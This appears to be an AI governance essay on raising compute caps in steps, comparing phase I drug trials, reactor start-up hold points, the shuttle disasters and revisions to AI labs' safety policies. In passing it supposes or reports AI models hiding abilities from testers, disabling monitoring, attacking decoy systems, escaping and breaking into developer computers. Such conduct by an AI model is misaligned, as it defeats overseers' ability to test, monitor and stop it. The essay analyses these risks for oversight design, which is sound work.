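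Teams running two pilots at the same time could also use each other's results. In *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)*, researchers amended their protocol so that results from a parallel British trial could influence their dose increases. American and Chinese testers could agree to delay the next checkpoint in both countries' pilots after a bad result in either.

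### Why a model is not a patient

The statistics of drug trials rely on many patients who react more or less independently. A new level of compute might produce only three or four models. Thousands of test conversations with one model are more like thousands of blood samples from one volunteer than a trial with thousands of patients. They can show how that model behaves in the tests, but they are little evidence of how the next developer's model will behave. If three models all prove safe, the earlier calculation for trials without a failure gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), so up to 63 per cent of models at that level could still be dangerous. Even this bound assumes the models are independent, and developers often use similar methods.

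Treating one volunteer first works so well in drug trials because harm usually stays with the person who took the drug, so the worst possible result is normally one death. An escaped or stolen model can harm people who had nothing to do with the test, so a single pilot doesn't limit the damage in the same way. Copies of the model's weights can also last indefinitely, whereas the body clears most drugs in time.

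Volunteers and doctors react to being part of a drug trial, so researchers often conceal who has received the drug and who has received the placebo. The drug itself does not react to being tested, but an AI model can, so testers would have to conceal the test from the model. A more capable model may be better at spotting the test, so results could become less reliable with each step as the potential harm grows.

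In AI training, the thing being tested also changes between steps. Each group in a drug trial gets the same drug, so doctors can learn something about higher doses from the results at low ones. Developers change their algorithms, data and reinforcement learning from one model to the next, so each increase in compute is tested on a partly new system. A single curve relating compute to harm would need constant correction, and the continual reassessment method could give a precise-looking answer from a curve that no longer applied.

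The most serious difference is that doctors in cancer trials find the limit by raising the dose until some patients suffer unacceptable side effects, then lowering it. If no such side effects appeared, doctors following any of these designs would keep raising the dose, so the designs cannot protect against the irreversible first failure that MIRI fears.

An authority could still use the method if it counted milder events as its dose-limiting toxicities. These could include a model attacking a decoy computer, disabling its monitoring inside a sealed test, or helping a novice past one stage of making a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Testers can observe such events many times without disaster and use them to adjust the next step. They would also need evidence that these events become more common before the real danger begins.

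## What does reactor start-up testing show?

Engineers also start a nuclear reactor in steps. Unlike doctors in a cancer trial, they don't have to exceed the limit to find it, because they calculate the reactor's full power before they build it. During start-up they hold the power at a series of levels, called plateaus, and compare the reactor's behaviour at each one with their predictions.

### From fuel loading to full power

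NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.68, describes a test programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would accept. Operators may propose other methods. Before loading any fuel, they typically spend at least nine months testing pumps, valves, alarms and emergency procedures. Start-up then takes at least another three months, in four stages:

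1. Staff load the fuel in small amounts while instruments count neutrons continuously. Engineers have already predicted how each addition will change the count and written down what to do if they are wrong.
2. Operators withdraw control rods, or dilute the neutron-absorbing boron in the water, until the chain reaction sustains itself. This point is called first criticality.
3. They run tests at low power, normally below 5 per cent, to check such things as how strongly each group of control rods slows the reaction.
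4. They raise the power to full, taking measurements at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.

The second stage shows how much a good physical model helps. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, but a small neutron source in the core keeps the instruments counting:

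neutron count = count from the source alone ÷ (1 − k)

The neutron count is 10 times what the source alone would give when k is 0.90, 20 times when k is 0.95 and 50 times when k is 0.98. Operators plot the inverse of these multiples (0.10, 0.05 and 0.02) and extend the line to zero to estimate where the reactor will become critical. They can therefore forecast the threshold from measurements made safely below it, and the forecast improves as they approach it.

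Above criticality, a reactor's power grows exponentially. Its period is the time in which power grows 2.72-fold, and the NRC advises operators not to pass through criticality with a period shorter than about 30 seconds. With a 30-second period, power takes 69 seconds to grow tenfold (30 × ln 10). If the control rods need three seconds to stop the reaction, power rises by only about a tenth in that time.

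The predictions for the later plateaus use the plant's real condition, not the pessimistic assumptions of the safety analysis. A reactor could stay well inside a pessimistic limit and still behave differently from the engineers' model, and only a realistic prediction would reveal this. An authority raising a compute cap could also compare test results with realistic forecasts. A model that scored far below its forecast would stay under any ceiling on dangerous abilities, but the authority should still not raise the cap further until it knew why. The testers might have elicited the ability badly, or the model might be hiding it.

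Operators also cause faults on purpose. For example, they trip the turbine at full power, and they show that they can shut the reactor down from outside the control room. The NRC wants them to arrange the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment, and to avoid any operating state the safety analysis has not covered. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The operators ran that test at a much lower reactor power than the test plan specified.

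### Who may release a hold point

Under Regulatory Guide 1.68, operators of pressurised-water reactors set hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of full power. The operator's own designated staff review the results and approve the next increase, so each hold point is only as independent as those staff are. The increases multiply the power by 2, 1.5 and 1.33, a similar pattern of shrinking steps to the one Penel and Kramar found in the typical cancer trial.

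The French nuclear regulator, ASN (ASNR since 2025), makes some of these decisions itself. Its *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) licensed Flamanville 3, a new reactor in Normandy, but required the owner, the state electricity company EDF, to obtain separate consent before first criticality and before going above 25 and 80 per cent of full power. EDF's internal reviewers also had to approve the core tests.

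| Stage | United States | Flamanville 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | Regulator | Regulator, through the operating licence |
| First criticality | Operator | Regulator |
| Above 25% | Operator | Regulator |
| Plateaus between 25% and 80% | Operator | Operator |
| Final rise to full power | Operator | Regulator, above 80% |

Two details of the French rules would transfer well to a compute scheme. Consent for criticality lapses if an unexpected fault appears and the regulator considers the repairs significant. An AI authority could likewise cancel its approval of a pilot run if the developer later changed the training method. EDF also had to send a draft of its final application after the tests at 60 per cent and update it after those at 80, so the regulator could start its review before EDF was waiting for an answer.

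### Fifteen months at Flamanville

The reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 3 September 2024. The next day, staff entered settings carelessly into the control system and set off an automatic shutdown signal, according to ASNR's *Lettre de suite des inspections réalisées en 2025* (2025). When EDF repeated this kind of work at the 25 per cent plateau in January, inspectors attended the briefing and checked that the staff had learned from the mistake.

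EDF applied on 21 January 2025 to go above 25 per cent power. It had to show that the core's monitoring and protection system worked and that the core behaved as designed. The regulator agreed ten days later (ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025)), but the reactor did not go above 25 per cent until April. In February, EDF found that a back-up cooling system was losing capacity. Staff found the problem in one of the system's two independent circuits, then checked the other and found similar deterioration. EDF had kept both circuits idle in a way that differed from the original design, and their heat exchangers had clogged.

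A second circuit protects a reactor only if the same cause can't disable both circuits, just as a second AI monitor helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

The next long interruption began on 19 June, when one of the three safety valves that protect the main cooling circuit from excess pressure leaked. EDF had stopped a similar leak in April with a temporary fix, but this time it shut the reactor down, repaired the valve and worked on a second one with possible early signs of trouble. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 16 juillet 2025* (2025) notes that EDF could hardly have detected the leaks in advance. EDF postponed its full-power target from summer to the end of autumn (Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville 3 full power delayed until autumn* (2025)).

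On 2 December, EDF applied to go above 80 per cent power. The regulator agreed on 12 December, having found nothing in its sample checks to prevent this (ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025)). The reactor reached full power two days later (EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025)).

The process took 467 days from first criticality. The two decisions on raising the power took 20 of those days, so the regulator's hold points caused only a small part of the delay. Equipment faults caused far more, and the company would have had to deal with those under any rules.

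The search for faults was due to continue after the start-up tests. In September 2026 the reactor was due to stop for almost a year for its first full inspection and a new reactor vessel lid (Boursorama, *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*, 2026). The regulator had limited how long EDF could use the original lid. An AI authority could also put an expiry date on part of an approval, for example by allowing a developer to use an untried monitoring system for only six months.

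ASNR considers that EDF ran the start-up tests well, but says the site still reported many significant safety events in 2025 compared with other French plants. Most came from how staff operated the reactor, and few from faulty equipment. A gate for AI should therefore examine the developer as well as the model. Before a pilot run, inspectors could have staff practise stopping a run and locking away the weights. They could also check that staff can stop the run without using the developer's computers, in case the model has broken into them. Reactor operators similarly practise shutting down the reactor from another room.

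### Vogtle 3 and 4

The operator of Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, found vibrating cooling pipes while preparing the reactor for start-up. While repairing them, workers found problems with a valve, a flange and the flow through the coolant pumps, according to S&P Global. These problems delayed the expected start of commercial service to May or June 2023.

Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) records that the reactor reached criticality on 6 March and full power 84 days later, on 29 May, after tests at 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent power. Commercial operation began on 31 July. First-of-a-kind parts of the plant outside the reactor caused several further delays during the tests.

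Vogtle 4 had the same design as Vogtle 3, so its staff could use what they had learned there. They finished a major round of tests without fuel in less than the planned 46 days. To get permission to load fuel, the operator had to document 364 inspections, tests and analyses. The NRC confirmed on 28 July 2023 that the reactor met the criteria, and workers loaded the fuel over three days in August.

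A faulty motor in a coolant pump then delayed Vogtle 4, and vibration delayed it again, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Even an almost identical machine can develop a new fault or repeat a known one. Lessons from an AI pilot run should carry over even less reliably, because the models differ more than the two reactors do.

### Two alarms at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, in Japan, had been out of service for almost 14 years when its owner, Tepco, tried to restart it in January 2026. An alarm failed to sound during a test on 17 January, and Tepco postponed the restart and corrected the fault. On 21 January it received the regulator's approval to begin test operation and started withdrawing control rods at 19:02 (World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*). The reactor became critical about an hour and a half later, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear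 industry body.

Operators had withdrawn 52 of the 205 control rods when an alarm sounded in the rod monitoring system shortly after midnight. The plant's chief decided to shut the reactor down and not restart it until staff had found the cause (Newsday, 2026). The alarm had detected small changes in one cable's current that were still within the safe range. Tepco changed the alarm's setting, restarted the reactor in February and moved its target for commercial operation from 26 February to 18 March or later (Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 reboots after delay*).

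Tepco stopped once because an alarm failed to sound and once because of a false alarm, which delayed start-up by a few weeks. A fallback rule should likewise stop work while the cause of a warning is still unknown. But changing a warning level after it has stopped the work is risky, even if the original setting was too sensitive. If an AI developer could relax a test it had failed, its tests would soon stop limiting it, so the authority should make that decision.

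### Raising the power beyond the original limit

An American reactor's licence sets its maximum power. To exceed that maximum, the operator needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve an increase, called a power uprate. The NRC approved 135 uprates over 23 years, ranging from 0.4 to 20 per cent above the original limits, according to Power Magazine.

Even these small increases can cause new problems. Boiling-water reactors have a steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam before it leaves the vessel. Faster steam can make the dryer vibrate until it cracks, and broken pieces could damage other equipment. NRC's *Power Uprates*, a training manual, gives the damaged dryer at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois as an example. Its owner, Exelon, promised NRC that it would use the inspection of one reactor's dryer to decide what to do about the other's,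 and would shut reactors down early if the results suggested serious deterioration.

At Nine Mile Point 2, in New York State, engineers measured the strain in the four main steam pipes as the power rose above the old limit. Teske (2012) describes how a computer model converted these measurements into loads on the dryer inside the vessel. At each power level the engineers calculated a stress ratio:

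stress ratio = permitted stress ÷ predicted stress

They used the results to draw limit curves that guided the next increase.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ratio is 1.80 at the old limit and the stress grows with the square of the steam flow. The ratio should then be 1.63 at 5 per cent more flow and 1.36 at 15 per cent more, which leaves a reasonable margin. But if the measurements at the 5 per cent plateau give 1.50, the stress is growing nearly with the fourth power of the flow, and on that trend the ratio would be only 1.07 at 15 per cent. The dryer is safe at the current plateau, but the original plan for the next plateau is wrong.

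Under Regulatory Guide 1.68, if the data indicate that the dryer might reach its structural limit, operators must reduce the power and recalculate the loads before they continue.

### What AI training lacks

Reactor start-up testing depends on a validated physical model, limits set in advance, fast automatic shutdown and a known maximum. AI developers have some of these. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but there is no equation for calculating from loss the chance that a model will attack a network or hide its aims. AI testers also have no equivalent of the inverse neutron count, which approaches zero as a reactor nears criticality.

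The physics of these reactors also helps correct small mistakes. When the fuel gets hotter, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the reaction. Operators check the strength of this effect as they raise the power. In an intelligence explosion, each gain would instead speed up the next.

Setting limits in advance requires no new science, and the hypothetical authority already publishes its failure criteria before testing. Under Flamanville's rules, the people who run a test must also know its pass criteria beforehand and allow for measurement error.

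A developer can stop a training run within seconds, but an automatic shutdown also needs a reliable signal. A reactor's instruments measure the reaction directly, whereas AI monitors have to infer what a model is doing from its actions and written reasoning. Anthropic took seven months to discover the break-in of January 2026. Some dangers also remain after a shutdown. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat and melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling. Similarly, stolen weights and escaped copies would remain a danger after a training run stopped.

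The largest difference is that a reactor has a known maximum power, while a stepwise compute scheme has no known final level. Engineers design the reactor's cooling, vessel and emergency systems for full power, so the tests at each plateau only have to confirm that one design works. AI developers can't build their safeguards for the final level at the start because they don't know what it will be.

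For this reason, raising the compute cap resembles a series of power uprates more than a single start-up. But it would take 13 successive increases of 20 per cent to exceed one tenfold step, and an uprated reactor is still largely the same machine. Each step in compute should therefore require a new safety analysis, rather than count as the next stage of a plan the authority has already approved.

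The start-up method fits better inside a single pilot run. The developer sets the run's final size in advance, say 10^27 FLOP, and can prepare containment and security for that size before training begins. Its own staff could review the model at each doubling of compute, while the authority would still decide whether the run could start and whether it could pass 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Governments could also agree on an endpoint for the whole scheme, much as Plan A stops its ceiling at top-expert level. Nobody has calculated that limit the way engineers calculate a reactor's full power, so it might be wrong. But developers would have a definite level of ability to design their safeguards for, and inspectors could test the safeguards against that level before the first step.

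## Does approval become routine?

An authority that raised a compute cap in steps would make the same kind of decision repeatedly, and its standards could slip. Its staff might come to accept warning signs because no harm followed earlier ones, a pattern sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Standards could also slip without any warning signs through a ratchet effect, in which each approved level becomes the new baseline, so going back looks like a loss and the next step looks small.

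### Challenger's damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but it had eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, counted heat damage in these joints on seven of the 24 earlier shuttle flights.

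After each incident, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. In 1985, after gas had burned through a main ring in another joint and reached the backup ring, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the problem. It then waived the constraint for flight after flight.

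The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to the way NASA officials described one of these incidents. Gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers intended no cracks. An AI authority could make the same mistake if a model got past two of three barriers and officials counted the third as proof of a safety margin.

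The flights were also weak evidence of safety. By the earlier calculation for trials without a failure, 24 safe flights are compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per flight. A stepwise scheme would have even less evidence, since it might have approved only three or four levels.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places held a conference call because forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how this limit softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

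The people on the call compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, and saw no clear pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. An authority should therefore keep clean test results as well as bad ones, or it may miss the conditions that make failures common.

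### Culture or power?

Vaughan (1996) concludes in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that NASA's culture led people into a disastrous mistake without misconduct. She also blames secrecy and the way knowledge stayed within separate parts of the organisation. She rejects the account given by the Rogers Commission and the press, who blamed managers for knowingly overriding their engineers to keep to a schedule.

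Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought this explanation substituted culture for power. Thiokol's engineers did object that night, and a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan doesn't deny the pressure to launch, but argues that years earlier it had already shaped what people regarded as normal.

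Vaughan's study also can't show how often tolerating a fault ends badly. After a disaster, investigators can trace every anomaly that staff had accepted, but organisations accept many anomalies that never lead to disaster.

An authority has to guard against both staff who stop noticing warnings and managers who overrule engineers. Outsiders and good records may help with the first problem, but they won't help with the second.

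### Columbia's foam strikes

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable images. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow such debris, but managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

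In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank had dented part of a booster. NASA flew twice more before its engineers were due to report on the cause, and Columbia was lost on the second of those flights. The board judged that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. NASA had had 17 years to learn from Challenger, so training staff to recognise the pattern is not enough.

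AI testers could likewise get used to attacks on decoy computers, which were suggested as warning signs in the section on drug trials. If 2 per cent of trials at one level produced such an attack and the authority approved the next step anyway, 3 per cent at the next level might look normal too.

### How an approved level becomes the baseline

The ratchet comes from how people compare gains and losses. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people typically gave a loss about twice as much weight as an equal gain. Suppose officials do the same, and models at a new level would bring benefits worth 10 units a year. Before approval, the benefits are a possible gain and any harm a possible loss, so officials refuse the step if they expect more than 5 units of harm a year.

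Once hospitals and companies use the models, withdrawing them means losing 10 units of benefit, which feels like losing 20. Avoiding harm now counts as a gain, so officials reverse the step only if they expect more than 20 units of harm. If they discover that the true harm is 15 units, they keep a compute level they would have refused at the start, even though nobody has ignored a warning.

A government that would never approve a thousandfold increase in one decision might also approve three tenfold increases in turn, because each time it would compare the proposal only with the level already in use. By the time of each decision, companies would have built data centres for the next level and would press for permission to use them.

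A patient-safety summary of Vaughan's book likens the normalisation of deviance to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists. Status quo bias describes the ratchet even better. A complete record of anomalies would do little to stop it, because the ratchet works by making it harder to go back.

### What three companies changed

AI companies have already revised their own safety rules as their models approached the limits those rules set. All 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explain how the company will update the policy, but only eight contain conditions for halting development. The table lists the main changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 and 2026.

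| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Looser | Abilities don't fall into neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser | The overall risk may have changed |
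| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser | The main dangers don't depend on theft by a few employees |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and safety case reviews for some internal uses | Tighter | Internal use can be dangerous too |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Ended its commitment to pause whatever competitors do; added Risk Reports and Roadmaps | Looser, with more disclosure | Unclear test results, politics, and measures no company can achieve alone |
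| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | — |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Ruled out counting AI's contribution to research as a crossed threshold if overall progress isn't speeding up | Narrower | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required monitoring when it trains its strongest models by reinforcement learning | Tighter | The July break-ins and Astra's hacking ability |

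The record is mixed on whether changes to limits and checks reflect learning or drift. A change looks like learning if it follows new evidence about the danger and the new check is at least as strong as the old one. It looks like drift if a limit moves just as a model reaches it, or because nothing has gone wrong so far.

Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests in October 2024 at least partly because of what it had learned. It said that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. The argument about insiders may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first applied it. An outside regulator should be suspicious of that timing even when the argument is good.

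The largest change was dropping the commitment to pause. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

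This retreat was deliberate, and Anthropic announced and explained it, so it doesn't fit Vaughan's account of people who don't notice their standards slipping. Perrow's emphasis on pressure and power fits it better. Competition also affects the other two companies' policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains the clause shown in the table, and Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its use of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

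Unclear test results would remain a problem even under a binding cap. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not use those tests to show that the risk was low, but the passes did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

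Anthropic's handling of its threshold for automated AI research is some evidence against drift toward routine approval. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that the threshold had been met, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met in a November filing, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day before that filing, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

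Meeting the threshold did not stop development. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. However, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

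Amodei announced a fourteen-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers fourteen days hopelessly short. He assumes for illustration that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself. At fourteen days each, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

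OpenAI's recent changes go in the other direction, but they came after an accident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI also decided that its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

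A company could also keep its written framework unchanged but lose the staff who make it work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, though Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this.

### When refusing is the safe choice for officials

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by being too slow to approve. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received a presidential award for refusing to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. The benefits lost to a refusal are much harder to notice, so a reviewer has little reason to hurry.

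Governments have tried to correct this. In 2024 the US Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power. In 1992 the FDA began working to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding holds, pressure to meet deadlines led to worse decisions.

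*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes countering excessive caution by setting a precedent that models will be approved. That may reassure companies that a pause is temporary, but it also builds the expectation of approval into the scheme. A better precedent would be to give companies a written answer by a fixed deadline, as suggested earlier. The authority could also publish an annual estimate of the benefits its refusals had delayed or prevented, such as medical research, next to the risks it believed it had avoided. Officials would then have to defend both figures. The estimate should not become a quota for approvals, because a government can usually reverse an unnecessary delay but not a catastrophe.

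### Making each decision count

Fixing the criteria before anyone knows the results prevents a "no-go" from becoming a vague concern overnight. But Anthropic's experience shows that tests go out of date, so the authority also needs a rule for changing them. It could apply a stricter criterion at once, but a looser one only to applications filed after the change. This would stop it from approving an application by relaxing the test that the developer's model had just failed.

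A total risk budget lets everyone see how the risks of small steps add up. Ten steps with a 1 per cent risk each carry a total risk of about 9.6 per cent, which few governments would accept in one decision. Suppose they instead allow 3 per cent for all ten steps, or about 0.3 per cent each. If assessors put the first three at 0.6 per cent each, the remaining seven can average only about 0.18 per cent. Taking more risk early therefore makes the later gates stricter, so approval does not get easier with each step.

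The risk budget is useful because governments that judge each step alone can end up accepting a total risk they would have rejected at the start, even though each step might well be worth its own risk. An economist might object that a risk the world has already survived shouldn't affect the next decision. The budget's main weakness is that assessors who want the scheme to continue could lower their estimates as the budget runs out.

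Reviewers who took no part in earlier approvals have no past decision to defend. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff. *Rolling Thresholds* would require the regulator's staff to sell relevant investments and wait before taking jobs in the industry. But few people are qualified, and newcomers may not know which past anomalies matter. The authority could give them a full list of past warnings and include a minority of experienced reviewers alongside them.

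Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They can see more than occasional visitors can, but through daily contact they may also come to share the staff's view of what is normal. The authority should rotate them and have someone else make the final decision.

A cap that falls back unless governments renew it would make the lower limit the default. If the cap had risen from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, for example, it would return to 10^26 after three years unless governments voted to keep it higher. But renewal can become routine too. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, a law that widened surveillance powers, and it kept renewing three of those parts until 2020. A sudden fallback would also disrupt hospitals and companies that relied on the newer models, so legislators would feel great pressure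 to renew. The fallback would be more believable if it stopped new training runs but let people keep using models that had shown no fault.

The authority could not go past an absolute ceiling without a new decision by the governments. The ceiling should limit effective compute or ability, not raw FLOP. Governments could still raise it when they reached it, but they would have to do so openly and could not present the change as another routine step.

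The original agreement should define the ceiling. Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined, expecting to fill them in later. By 2026 it thought some of the protections it had outlined for those levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and it rewrote its policy before its models reached them.
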